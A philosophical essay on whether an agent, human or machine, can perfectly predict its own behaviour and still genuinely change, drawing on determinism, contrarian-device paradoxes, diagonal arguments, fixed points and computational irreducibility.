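# Perfect Self-Prediction and the Possibility of Genuine Change

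## What would perfect self-prediction be, and what counts as genuine change?

Perfect self-prediction is a correct and certain forecast by an agent, whether a person or a machine, of its own future behaviour. To make one, the agent needs a self-model, which is a part of the agent that represents the agent itself and that it can use to forecast what it will do. Philosophers have discussed such forecasts mostly in connection with free will, asking whether someone's decisions would still be decisions if she could calculate them in advance. A related question is whether such an agent could change. People learn things, drop old convictions, and sometimes become someone their younger selves would not have recognised, but it is not obvious that an agent could do any of this if it knew every step beforehand.

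Suppose an agent holds a correct, minute-by-minute record of everything it will do in the next ten years. The record includes its meals, its train journeys and the full text of the resignation letter it will write in year four. The agent can read any entry.

An earlier version of this record appears in Goldman's *Actions, Predictions, and Books of Life* (1968), in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect* (2012). Goldman imagines finding an old library book with his own name as its title. The book describes his past accurately, down to the minute he took it off the shelf, and he decides to prove it wrong. He finds an entry predicting that in eighteen minutes he will be reading that same entry, so he shuts the book. Then he daydreams, misremembers the predicted time as 3:19, and notices that it is already 3:21. He opens the book to check and so reads the entry at 3:21, the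 time it had actually predicted.

Goldman wanted to show that a determined world with correct predictions in it could look very much like ours. Perhaps it could, but the book of predictions in his example is correct only because its reader gets confused about the time at exactly the right moment. By contrast, Fred, in Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011), reads in his own book which socks he will put on and then puts on the other pair, so no correct book that he can read is possible. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, grant that a book like Goldman's might exist in some universe, but they call it a "quirky exception" because it would depend on a series of coincidences that the laws of that universe do nothing to ensure.

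So we can't simply assume that the record can exist. But suppose for now that it does, and that the agent worked it out for itself instead of finding it on a shelf. The origin matters because a self-prediction has to be information *about* the future, which someone derives from the past by applying laws. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) distinguishes this from information *from* the future, which nobody could derive and which would be like a look into a crystal ball. Goldman's book is in effect information from the future.

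### The worry

Suppose the record shows the agent giving up its religion in year six, after a long argument with a friend. The agent can read that argument now. If the argument convinces it, the agent changes today, and in year six it only acts out a change it has already made. If the argument doesn't convince it, the agent knows that reasons it now thinks bad will one day persuade it, and it can only wait for that to happen. Either way, it does not seem to make any progress in year six. The same reasoning applies to every other lesson and change of heart in the ten years, so it is hard to see what the ten years add. The agent already has a written account of whatever it will become, and it seems only to carry out what it already is.

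The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* illustrates a related fear with a demon who could calculate a person's whole life a century before the birth. The demon watches the person live it and smiles, as if at a marionette that knows nothing of its strings. The holder of the record is both demon and marionette, but the two fears have different sources. People fear being the marionette because deterministic laws would control their lives, whether or not a demon predicted anything. They fear the record because of the knowledge it gives, which would be just as alarming if it came from a crystal ball in a world with no deterministic laws.

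A description of a change is different from the change itself, but this distinction doesn't settle whether an agent can still undergo a change after reading about it. The agent plainly can in some cases, but in others, reading the description seems to leave nothing more to undergo.

### Which forecast?

"Perfect self-prediction" covers several claims of very different strength, and an argument against one of them may leave another untouched.

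Failing to predict a single act is different from failing to predict a whole life. One act that an agent cannot predict is enough to refute the claim that it can predict everything, and Rummens and Cuypers argue this way. But the agent may still be able to predict almost everything else. Fred's psychologist cannot show him a correct forecast about his socks, but Fred may be perfectly predictable at work.

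Forecasts also differ in how detailed they are. A record on which the agent "trains as a nurse, leaves after two years and takes up carpentry" could be correct and certain and still leave the agent nearly everything to find out, while an exact record would leave much less. Yet the outline can be harder to predict than the detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an idealised billiard table with a curved obstacle on it. Someone who notes every thirty seconds which quarter of the table the ball is in will get a sequence that looks random, but if they note its position ten times a second, in two-centimetre squares, they will see an orderly path.

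Perfect self-prediction, as defined above, covers only behaviour, whereas Goldman's book also contains his thoughts (he is "in a reverie" at 3:17). An agent could know that it will weep at a funeral in March without knowing what the grief will be like. But behaviour includes everything the agent will say and write, so it would still know in advance any thoughts it will express. If it is going to publish a proof in year eight, its prediction already includes that proof.

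The record is supposed to be certain and to exist before the decisions it predicts, whereas most everyday self-forecasts come after a decision. Someone knows that she will be at the dentist on Thursday because she has decided to go. Soteriou, in *Determining the Future*, distinguishes this from ordinary prediction. Someone who predicts the tide takes the stance of waiting for it and cannot drop the belief unless her evidence changes, whereas someone who has decided to act treats her assumption about the future as one she must make true, and may drop it whenever she changes her plans, even without new evidence. Deciding doesn't give her certainty either. Oldenquist (1967), in *Self-Prediction*, observed that a person who has decided may still falter, change his mind or die tomorrow.

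Last, the forecast may or may not reach the agent. Even in self-prediction, a machine could compute a forecast of its own output and write it to a file that the rest of the machine never opens. Once the forecast does reach the part that decides, it becomes one more cause of the decision. Oldenquist gives the example of Jones, who predicts that he will take the easy way out as usual, and then does the opposite to prove to himself that he can do better. Oldenquist also mentions a crude remedy for cases where one person predicts another, which is to lock the forecaster in a dungeon so that he cannot pass the forecast on. This remedy is not available to a person predicting himself, because he is also the forecaster.

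The ten-year record meets the stricter standard for perfect self-prediction in nearly every respect. It describes everything the agent will do, in exact detail, before the agent decides, and the agent reads it.

### Determinism and Laplace's intelligence

Determinism is relevant because it seems to provide the material for such a record. A world is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Rummens and Cuypers write this as Uₜ = f(U₀), where U₀ is the universe's initial state, Uₜ is its state at any later time, and f is a law-like function that gives exactly one later state for each initial state.

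The French mathematician Laplace gave the most famous description of perfect prediction in *Essay on probabilities* (1814). He imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and can do the necessary calculations. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain". He took astronomy as his model. Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were a single comet, and had correctly predicted its next return. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows its path just as regularly as a planet does, and that its motion seems to be a matter of chance only because of our ignorance. He did not expect people to overcome that ignorance, and wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he had described.

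Laplace's intelligence is an external predictor, imagined as outside the world it predicts, so its forecasts affect nothing there. An embedded predictor is part of the world it predicts, so its forecasts can affect what happens. Every self-predictor is embedded. Rummens and Cuypers point out that an external forecast is not an event in the world, so it can always match whatever happens there. An embedded forecast is a physical part of the world, such as ink on paper or a pattern in a memory. In a deterministic universe, the earlier state of things fixes both the forecast and the act it is about, but their agreement is a further condition that determinism does not guarantee.

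Predictors can often ignore how making a prediction affects the thing predicted. Calculating Jupiter's orbit has some gravitational effect on Jupiter, but astronomers can ignore it. An agent's thoughts about what it will decide tomorrow are harder to ignore because, as Oldenquist noted, they are among the most likely causes of that decision.

Besides feedback, distant influences are an obstacle to perfect self-prediction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary looks up one night, notices a bright blue star and stays outside a little longer. The state of the whole solar system a month earlier did not fix that she would, since the starlight had not yet reached it. To fix what she does a month ahead, one needs the state of everything within a light-month. For the ten-year record the distance is ten light-years, and light from the edge of that region reaches the agent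 on the last day. Ismael adds that however much an embedded agent has found out about the past, the laws allow for something else that will interfere, so the agent never has the complete state to calculate from. Most of what is out there will not affect anybody's decade, but a forecast that is supposed to be certain must account for anything that could.

So an agent in a deterministic world may be unable to write its own record. Conversely, parts of a world could be highly predictable even if the world as a whole were not deterministic. Nobody knows whether our world is deterministic. Many physicists believe that quantum mechanics has refuted determinism, but a deterministic version of quantum mechanics, named after David Bohm, casts doubt on that.

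### Four kinds of change

"Change" needs to be defined as carefully as "prediction". Change of behaviour is the least demanding kind. A commuter who takes the train until March and cycles from April has changed what she does, and even a thermostat changes what it does every evening. The record is compatible with this kind of change because it includes both the train journeys and the later cycling.

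Learning is change in what an agent knows or is able to do. Once the commuter has learned to mend a puncture, she has changed, even on days when her tyres are sound. The record complicates this. If it contains every word she will say to a friend about mending punctures, it contains the instructions, and if she can follow them today, she has already learned the skill. Physical skills may be harder to acquire this way, since reading that she will ride a bicycle does not teach her to balance on one.

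A change of values is a change in what an agent cares about or in the standards by which it judges. A hunter may come to think hunting is wrong without learning any new facts about deer. If he foresees this change, he has to assess his future judgment by the standards he will then reject. Such a change goes deeper than learning but need not involve it, since a blow to the head can alter what a man cares about without his learning anything.

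Open-ended change is the most demanding form. It keeps producing new kinds of state or behaviour without settling or repeating. A single conversion, however deep, does not qualify if the convert never changes again. Biological evolution is the usual example, and a long scientific tradition might be another. Confirming that an agent's change is open-ended would take an endless record, because an agent that kept changing for ten years could still settle down in year eleven.

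Someone who thinks that a perfect self-predictor could never genuinely change must mean some kind of change other than a change in behaviour. Which kind they mean matters a good deal, because foreknowledge seems to interfere with each one differently.

### Undetermined, unforeseen, new

Three further ideas are easy to confuse: an undetermined future, a future the agent does not foresee, and a future that contains something new.

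An event can be unpredictable without involving growth. Nobody foresees how a tossed coin will land, but nobody grows from the toss. The result may even be determined, since studies of coin-flipping that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites found that identical starting conditions give identical results when outside interference is excluded. If a coin's fall depended on genuine quantum chance, it would be undetermined, but the result would still only be heads or tails.

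Parents and teachers can predict years ahead which school year a child will learn to read in, yet learning to read is one of the largest changes she will ever go through. The ability is new to her, though not to the world, and that is enough for growth. Whether anything determined the change is a separate question. Even physicists who believe in quantum chance expect the light to come on when they press the switch, because they agree that chance mostly averages out in large things.

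Similarly, freedom doesn't depend on whether behaviour can be predicted. Rummens and Cuypers imagine someone predicting that a man will help his neighbour fix a shed tomorrow. If he sees no good reason not to help, the prediction doesn't make him less free. And a contrarian device, which is built to do the opposite of any prediction it receives about its behaviour, proves every such prediction wrong but is not free.

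The child's case is weaker evidence against the worry than it seems, though, because only her parents foresee that she will read, and only in outline. If she had known beforehand every word she would make out on the page and what each one meant, it is hard to see what would have been left for her to learn. Her case shows that people can grow in ways someone else has foreseen, but it leaves open whether they can grow in ways they themselves have foreseen in full detail.

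The first question is whether perfect self-prediction is possible, given that the forecast is one of the causes of what it forecasts and that some processes are computationally irreducible. Nobody can find the outcome of such a process with much less work than running it. The second question is what an agent would lose by predicting itself perfectly. This matters even if no agent could ever write a complete record of what it will do, because many agents foresee a good part of it.

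## Does self-reference make perfect self-prediction impossible?

A self-prediction can influence the act it describes, so a complete prediction has to account for its own influence. Since 1950, several philosophers have argued that this makes perfect self-prediction impossible even in a deterministic world. A well-known proof in computer science appears to support them, and the proof is sound, but it rules out less than some of them believe.

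### From Popper to Scriven

The philosopher of science Karl Popper started the debate in 1950 with a two-part paper on indeterminism in physics. He gave three arguments, summarised by Rummens and Cuypers, that a predicting machine cannot fully predict its own future. In the first two, a machine that describes itself must also describe its own describing, and it can't hold enough information about itself to complete the description. The third uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results, which imply that a consistent formal system containing arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a machine whether it will later be able to settle the consistency of the information it has at that time. He argued that because the machine can't settle that question, it can't predict now whether it will succeed.

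Rummens and Cuypers reply that someone could build a better machine, which prints an error message whenever anyone asks it a mathematical question. Printing the message is a physical event like any other, so the machine could easily predict it. This seems right, since a student can be certain that he will leave an exam question blank without knowing the answer to it.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist who studied the brain, moved the argument from machines to human choices in a series of papers from 1960 onwards. His scenario, recently revived in Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, treats the brain as clockwork. A computer has gathered all the relevant facts about a woman's brain and surroundings without disturbing her, and it forecasts that she will order the soup. If nobody tells her, the forecast may well be right. If she reads it, her brain takes in new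 information, but the forecast was made for a brain without that information.

The computer can try to correct for this by calculating what she would order if she read the forecast and believed it, and it may even find a forecast that would then come true. She would be right to believe that forecast, but she would not be wrong to reject it, because rejecting it would put her brain in a different state from the one the computer assumed. An eclipse, by contrast, will happen on Tuesday whether or not she believes the astronomers. MacKay concluded that no one is unconditionally bound to believe a forecast of their own choice.

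MacKay also concluded that statements about a future choice are neither true nor false until the person chooses. Rummens and Cuypers reject this because it implies that a forecast is true only if it would stay true whatever anyone learned or believed about it. That condition is far too strict, since "She will order the soup" is true if she orders the soup, even if reading the sentence would have made her order the fish. But MacKay's more modest point still holds, that a forecast for someone who will read it has to describe what she does after reading it.

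In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Scriven imagined a chooser who wants to avoid doing whatever a predictor expects, and who has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor. She doesn't need to be shown the prediction, because she can work it out herself and then do something else. Scriven concluded that no one could predict her choice from that information, however complete it was.

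Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had assumed the predictor and the chooser could both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work through the chooser's reasoning, which includes her attempt to work through his. So how much each must calculate depends on how much the other does, and there may be no way to allot them time that lets both finish. If there isn't, at least one of them will run out of time, and Scriven's argument rests on a false assumption.

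This is a good reply to Scriven, but a simpler set-up avoids it. If the predictor has to announce its forecast by a deadline, the chooser can read the forecast and do the opposite without calculating anything.

### The red and green lights

A machine can defy a prediction as well as a person can. Ismael describes a contrarian device in its simplest form, a box with a green light and a red light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. In Takács's version, the predictor must record its forecast at 11:59 by pressing a coloured button, and the box lights a lamp at noon. The predictor will be wrong even if it knows all the laws of nature and exactly how the box works, has unlimited computing power, and has been warned what the box is for.

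Rummens and Cuypers express this in three equations. Let P be the prediction and A the action, each either 0 (green) or 1 (red). The prediction is right only if P = A, but the box ensures that A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution. More knowledge or speed wouldn't help, because the predictor isn't missing any knowledge and the box responds to whatever the predictor has pressed by 11:59.

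Everything that happens here is determined. Suppose the predictor finds no correct answer and presses green by default. The red lamp will come on at noon, and everyone, including the predictor, can foresee this. The predictor knows what will happen but cannot use the button to report it.

The unpredictability that Scriven attributed to *human* behaviour also occurs in nonhuman systems such as the box. Rummens and Cuypers cite psychological research on "reactance" as evidence that some people are contrary. But Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, gets the same effect from a program of about a dozen lines, which asks the user to predict its choice and then makes the other one.

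### A program that consults its own predictor

The box gets its forecast from someone else, but a self-predictor has to produce its own. A standard argument in computer science covers this case, and *Uncomputability and free will* (Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth, 2012) applies it to agents.

Suppose someone has written a program A that predicts other programs. Given the text of any program and an input, A reports in a finite time whether that program will output 0 or 1. The text of a program is only a string of symbols, so it can itself serve as an input, even to the same program. Now someone writes another program, R, which works like this:

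1. R receives the text of some program, p.
2. R runs A to find out what p will output when its input is its own text.
3. If A reports 0, R outputs 1. If A reports 1, R outputs 0.

Finally, someone runs R on the text of R. In its second step, R uses A to predict what R will output when given its own text, which is the computation already under way. If A reports 0, R outputs 1, and if A reports 1, R outputs 0, so A is wrong either way. A could avoid a wrong answer only by never answering, but then it would not be the predictor we assumed. So no program can correctly predict every program.

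Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after a method that Georg Cantor introduced in 1891. In 1936 Alan Turing used it on what we now call the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever, such as one that counts upwards in search of the largest number. The halting problem asks for a single procedure that will tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. If there were one, someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, runs for ever if the answer is "it will finish", and finishes if the answer is "it won't". Either answer would be wrong, so no such procedure can exist, and the halting problem is undecidable. Dorst points out in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that this program is also a contrarian device.

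The halting problem doesn't rule out the ten-year record, because the record covers a fixed period. Syrakos observes that anyone can find out what a program will have done after a trillion steps by running it for a trillion steps, but no general method can determine whether it will *ever* do a certain thing. He imagines that he is immortal and that someone simulates his body to find out whether he will ever say "abibliophobia". The simulation could show that he won't say it in the next thousand years without showing whether he will say it in the year after.

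A version of the diagonal argument with a deadline is more relevant. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) shows how to construct, for any deterministic predictor that always answers within a fixed time, a laboratory experiment that it will get wrong. The construction depends on Kleene's recursion theorem, by which, roughly, a programmer can always write a program that has access to its own complete text. This lets the experiment's controller give the predictor a full description of the experiment, receive the forecast, and adjust the equipment to produce the opposite result. In the proposed optical set-up, a single photon can reach either of two detectors, and the controller chooses the setting that sends it to the one the predictor did not name. Since the predictor has to answer in time, it can't avoid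 error by running for ever.

As a remedy, Wani and colleagues also suggest that engineers can block the path by which a forecast reaches the controls during the same run, though this excludes some useful designs. An agent whose forecasts never reached the part that decides would be safe in the same way, but it would never read its own record.

Kleene's theorem weakens Popper's claim that a machine cannot describe itself, since a program can contain its own complete text. But that text is much shorter than a record of everything that passes through the program's memory as it runs. Syrakos argues that no computer could store all the future contents of its own memory in that same memory. Working out the behaviour from the text also takes time, which is a problem even if the program doesn't do the opposite of what is predicted.

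The physicist David Wolpert has proved a theorem about "inference devices", which are anything people can set up to answer questions about the world the device belongs to, whether by calculating, measuring or remembering. Wani and colleagues summarise the theorem as showing that, for any such device, there is a physical situation that forces it to contradict its own prediction. Ismael gives an example in *The Open Universe*. Someone asks a computer with a vast database of physical facts whether the answer it is about to display is "no". If it displays "no", the correct answer was "yes", and vice versa. Yet the question is about an ordinary fact, which word will appear on a screen, and another computer could answer it correctly.

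But the computer could still predict itself here. It could store in its memory the forecast that it will display "yes", and then display "yes". The displayed answer would be wrong, but the stored forecast would be right. Ismael's question prevents the computer from giving a true answer, but not from foreseeing what it will do. To make the stored forecast wrong too, someone would have to wire the screen to show the opposite of whatever is in the memory.

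### What the box reveals

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the predictor fails to predict what the box will do, but they disagree about why, and about whether we can learn anything about determinism from this.

Rummens and Cuypers count equations to show that a predictor can fail because it is embedded in the system it predicts. The initial state and the laws supply one equation for the prediction P and one for the action A. An external predictor adds a third unknown, its forecast P*, and a third equation, P* = A, so there is always a solution. An embedded predictor has only P, so the requirement that P = A is a third equation for two unknowns, and there may be no solution. To rule out this failure, the predictor would need what Popper called a "one-way membrane", which would let it receive information from the thing it predicts without influencing it. Rummens and Cuypers say that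 no such membrane can physically exist, and in self-prediction it would have to divide the agent in two.

Victor Gijsbers, whose argument Takács reports, denies that putting the predictor outside the universe is enough to avoid the paradox. If the predictor makes its forecasts by a procedure that a machine inside the universe can also follow, the machine can work out the forecast and do the opposite. In Gijsbers's view, the paradox comes from the limits of computation and has the same structure as Turing's proof.

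In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) accepts that Gijsbers's example works but finds it artificial, and says that nothing is undecidable in other clear cases of the paradox. The box example supports his view, because it allows only two forecasts and anyone can easily check that both fail. Ismael likewise argues that solving the halting problem would not help an agent predict its own decisions, because the agent could still take the result and do the opposite. Gijsbers does expose a weakness in the idea of an external predictor, however. Rummens himself now says that it isn't clear what powers such a predictor is supposed to have, and that philosophers should probably drop the notion.

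Gijsbers's argument is also limited, because a machine that defies one prediction procedure may be easy for another to predict. The program R always defeats A, but if A answers by a deadline, anyone else can predict R by running a copy of R, provided that R never consults their forecast.

Takács sides with Popper and Gijsbers, and objects that Rummens and Cuypers overlook the case in which the predictor and the predicted agent are the same. Her example is Peter, whose brain calculates from the laws of nature and its own present state that he will do P. Reading this prediction on a monitor changes the state of his brain, and the new state may lead to a different prediction, P′. If he reads P′, his brain changes again, and so on. Takács concludes that Peter can never get ahead of this process, so self-prediction is impossible in principle.

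This doesn't follow, because Takács shows that reading a forecast *can* make it out of date, but the argument works only if it always does. Suppose Peter reads that he will have porridge for breakfast, and this has no effect on what he eats. Then P′ is the same as P, and the sequence stops at once. The regress does show that a self-forecast has to take its own effect into account, as MacKay had already pointed out.

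Popper drew an even stronger conclusion, that the universe itself is not deterministic. This does not follow, because the box's behaviour is completely determined and the predictor still cannot announce it correctly. Takács argues against "scientific determinism", which includes predictability by definition, so her argument does not affect ordinary determinism.

Ismael thinks that determinism doesn't imply that a perfect predictor is possible, because no part of the universe has access to the total state that fixes the future. If some part did, she argues, the result would resemble a time-travel paradox. John Earman described a rocket that fires a probe into the past unless its sensor has already detected the probe arriving, so that it apparently fires only if it doesn't. A perfect predictor connected to a device that does the opposite of whatever is predicted would likewise give information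 about the future to something that prevents that future.

This is a good reason to doubt that a Laplacean intelligence could live inside the universe it predicts, but it doesn't explain why the predictor fails with the box. Nobody needs the total state of the universe to understand a gadget on a table, and a bystander who sees which button the predictor pressed will predict the lamp correctly every time. Ismael's separate explanation for the failure is that every route from the earlier facts to the lamp passes through the prediction itself. A predictor with complete information would still face that difficulty, and so would a self-predictor. Her point about interference therefore matters more here than her point about the total state.

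Syrakos is the most dismissive of the four. He imagines a row of dominoes and a heavy block that fits into either of two slots. In one slot the block props up the last domino, and in the other it lets the domino fall. Someone has to predict what the domino will do and indicate the prediction by placing the block. To predict that the domino will fall, they must put the block where it props the domino up, and to predict that it will stand, they must put the block where it lets the domino fall. Without the word "predict", the task is to prop the domino up and have it fall, or to leave it unsupported and have it stand. Nobody can do that, because the dominoes obey the laws that govern them. Syrakos concludes that the paradox has no bearing on determinism.

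He then gives the job to a computer that simulates everything in a sealed room, including itself. The simulation runs until the computer is due to move the block, then stalls because the move depends on a result that the simulation hasn't reached yet. If the computer assumes that the domino will fall, the simulation shows it standing. If the computer starts again from that result, the simulation shows the domino falling, and the results keep alternating forever.

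Dorst agrees that the encounter between predictor and box is logically impossible but wants to know why, just as mathematicians look for a proof that explains a theorem they have already proved. Dorst's explanation is that laws of nature are only summaries of everything that ever happens, so an agent with a contrarian device in its future cannot yet know what the laws are. This assumes a lot of metaphysics to explain a simple case. Syrakos's explanation assumes less and seems sufficient. It also traces the problem to how the system responds to the forecast, which varies between agents.

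### Which agents can be right about themselves?

The diagonal proof shows that every predictor is wrong about some agent, but it does not show that every agent is wrong about itself. For example, a program that prints "I am about to print 0" and then prints 0 correctly predicts its next output every time.

An agent reads a forecast of its choice between two acts, 0 and 1, before it chooses. To be right, the forecast must be a fixed point, meaning that it remains true after the agent has reacted to it. Rummens and Cuypers write this condition as P = f(P), where P is the forecast and f gives the act that follows each forecast. With two acts, there are four possible patterns of response.

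| Agent | Act after reading "0" | Act after reading "1" | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | 1 | 0 | none |
| Conformist | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Stubborn, prefers 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stubborn, prefers 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the table, three of the four patterns have at least one fixed point, and only the contrarian has none. This suggests that Rummens and Cuypers are wrong to describe the conformist, which they call a fatalist, as an exception to the rule that P = f(P) has no solution. With more acts to choose from, the share of patterns without a fixed point rises, but not by much. For n acts it is ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ, which is 25% for two acts and about 35% for ten, and never exceeds 37%. Real agents don't get their patterns of response at random, so these figures are not the odds that a given person can predict herself. But they show that an equation with the forecast on both sides often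 has a solution.

The stubborn agent is the easiest to predict, since the forecast makes no difference to what it does. The conformist is odder because either forecast would come true, so its pattern of response does not determine which one it should make. Similarly, if someone asks the computer in Ismael's database example what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct. Ismael thinks that deciding resembles answering this question, because a decision is a kind of forecast that makes itself true. Such a forecast still meets the definition of perfect self-prediction if the agent is certain of it and it is correct, although the agent did not discover anything by making it.

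People often respond to forecasts by degrees. Suppose a fairly contrary woman reads that she will go to a party with probability p, and then goes with probability 0.9 − 0.6p. If she reads that she certainly won't go (p = 0), she goes nine times in ten, and if she reads that she certainly will (p = 1), she goes only three times in ten. Both forecasts are wrong. A correct forecast must satisfy p = 0.9 − 0.6p, which gives 1.6p = 0.9, so p = 0.5625. If she reads that she has a 56.25% chance of going, that is her actual chance.

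She could also find this number by repeated correction, the method that failed for the dominoes. A forecast of 0.5 produces a response of 0.6, which she uses as her next forecast. That produces 0.54, which produces 0.576, which produces 0.5544. Each correction is smaller than the one before, and the forecasts approach 0.5625.

In 1954, the economist Herbert Simon showed that a published election forecast can be correct even though voters read it and react to it, as long as a small change in the forecast produces only a small change in the reaction. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed the same thing that year for public forecasts such as those of prices, which traders react to. A graph shows why this is true for a single probability. If we plot the agent's probability of acting against the forecast, the curve cannot lie below 0 at a forecast of 0, or above 1 at a forecast of 1. An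 unbroken curve must therefore somewhere meet the diagonal line on which forecast and response are equal.

An accurate forecast is possible even for someone who defies forecasts in a continuous way, acting with probability 1 − p when told she will act with probability p. Her fixed point is one half, since she acts with probability one half when that is the forecast. No forecast is accurate for someone who always acts when the forecast is below one half and never acts otherwise, because her probability of acting jumps from 1 to 0 at one half and never equals the forecast.

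The woman in the example is still not a perfect self-predictor. She knows her exact odds of going to the party, but perfect self-prediction requires certainty, and she is far from certain whether she will go. When her response is contrary enough to defeat both definite forecasts, the best forecast she can read is an accurate probability.

The ten-year record needs a fixed point for all of its entries together, not just for one choice, because they must all remain true after the agent has read them. For example, the agent might read its year-four resignation letter today, notice a clumsy sentence and resolve to write a better one, which would make the record wrong. A corrected record would contain the better sentence, but the agent might then want to improve the next paragraph. If it eventually runs out of corrections, the record can contain the resulting letter, which the agent could read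 today and still write word for word in year four. An agent that would find something to improve in every possible version has no fixed point, so no correct record that it reads can contain its letter.

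## Can an agent know what it will do without going through every step?

There might be a complete record of the agent's next ten years that would stay true even after the agent read it. But the agent would have to find that record before the ten years were over. That is possible only if there is a quicker way to work out what it will do than doing it.

We can predict the outcome of some processes without going through every step. In Pioneer Works' *Picture This*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram gives the example of an idealised planet that circles its star a million times. We can calculate its final position from a formula, without tracing each orbit. Since the early 1980s Wolfram has argued that many other processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that they allow no such shortcut.

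### Rule 90 and Rule 30

The standard examples are cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, and a rule that determines the colours of the next row from those of the row above. Under Rule 90, a cell is black if exactly one of its upper-left and upper-right neighbours is black. If we start with a single black cell and apply the rule six times, what colour is the cell two places to the right of the centre?

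Counting routes is quicker than drawing all six rows. The starting cell's influence travels down diagonally, one place left or right at each step. To end up two places to the right after six steps, a route must go right four times and left twice, and those moves can be ordered in C(6,4) = 15 ways. Under Rule 90, two black cells cancel each other out, so a cell is black if an odd number of routes reach it. Fifteen is odd, so this cell is black. The centre cell of the same row has C(6,3) = 20 routes, so it is white.

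To find the colour of a cell in a distant row, we only need to know whether its binomial coefficient is odd. C(n,k) is odd exactly when n, written in binary, has a 1 everywhere that k has a 1. Six is 110 in binary and four is 100, so C(6,4) is odd. One million has twenty binary digits, so we can find the colour of any cell in row one million with twenty comparisons, whereas drawing all the rows up to it would take about a trillion cell updates.

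Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. Call the three cells above a given cell p, q and r, from left to right, and let black be 1 and white 0. The new cell is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Without the product qr, this would be Rule 150, which also has a shortcut. To find the colour of the cell next to the centre in row n, we write n in binary and count the unbroken run of ones at the end. The cell is black if the count is odd. In Rule 30, a single black cell grows into a pattern with some order on its left side and apparent disorder elsewhere. Its centre column starts black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and nobody has found a formula for the rest.

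In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether the effort of finding the nth cell grows at least in proportion to n. The obvious method updates about n² cells. Wolfram had already tried statistical tests and neural networks without finding any regularity, and he knew that the column does not start repeating within its first billion cells.

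None of this proves that there is no shortcut. Mathematicians can rarely prove that a particular calculation has to be long, and they have wrongly assumed it before. Until the 1990s, they thought that finding the nth digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995, Simon Plouffe discovered a method that skips them, although the effort still grows at least in proportion to n.

Wolfram's questions still seemed to be open in September 2026. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) shows that the centre column can't be all one colour, but leaves open whether it settles into a longer repeating pattern. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) considers one kind of shortcut, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of n, lowest first, and gives the colour. Four states are enough for the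 Rule 150 column described above, but the Rule 30 column would need at least 8,191. This makes a simple formula of that kind look unlikely, but it doesn't exclude a larger machine or a different method.

So nobody has proved the best-known example of irreducibility to be irreducible, and the case for human behaviour is weaker still.

### Why simulating oneself takes too long

If an agent's behaviour is irreducible, however, the agent can forecast an act only by simulating itself step by step. Each simulated step takes the agent at least one real step, so the simulation cannot reach the act before the agent does. If each simulated step takes ten real ones, an agent that starts simulating its ten-year record today will finish in a hundred years.

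The agent is also running the simulation during those steps, so a full simulation must include itself, just as Popper's self-describing machine had to describe its own describing. Syrakos's computer in the sealed room got stuck because its forecast determined what the domino would do. An agent that simulates itself in full has a problem even if its forecast influences nothing, because the forecast isn't ready before the agent does what it was meant to predict.

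This argument applies only when the agent has to go through all its steps. A program that counts to a billion and then prints "done" can predict that output before it starts counting, because the counting doesn't affect what it prints.

The parts of an agent can also run at different speeds. Suppose a robot moves its arm according to a slow planning routine, and has a processor that can run the same routine a thousand times faster. The processor can work out the arm's next movement long before the routine does. If the routine will read the forecast, the processor can try different forecasts on its copy until it finds a fixed point, which is a forecast that stays correct after the routine reads it, if one exists. The robot cannot use this method to predict the processor's own steps before they happen. But perfect self-prediction concerns only behaviour, so the timing argument rules it out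 only if the behaviour depends on what the fastest part of the agent does.

### Lloyd's theorem about deciders

The physicist Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, turned the timing argument into a theorem. His "deciders" are programs that receive a description of a problem and answer yes or no. If they have unlimited time, no method can tell in every case what a decider will answer, or whether it will answer at all, because the halting problem is undecidable. Lloyd therefore gives them a deadline of T steps and counts a failure to answer by then as a no. His example is a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee by a certain moment. Anyone can then find out what a decider will answer by running it until the deadline.

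Lloyd proves that any method that can forecast the decisions of every decider must sometimes take longer than the deadline T. If a method always met the deadline, a programmer could use it to build a decider that also met the deadline but contradicted the forecast, as in the diagonal argument. Lloyd applies the same reasoning to a decider that answers questions about its own decisions and concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

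The theorem implies only that any method that works for all deciders is sometimes slow. It doesn't quite support that slogan, because it does not imply that every decider takes longer to predict than to run. For example, a decider that idles for a million steps and then always answers yes is easy to predict.

Lloyd supplies a better counterexample. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, with posole instead of rice. Until he chose, he felt that anything was possible, but his wife knew all along what he would order. Because she could remember his earlier lunches, she didn't need to simulate his deliberation, and Lloyd could have used the same memories.

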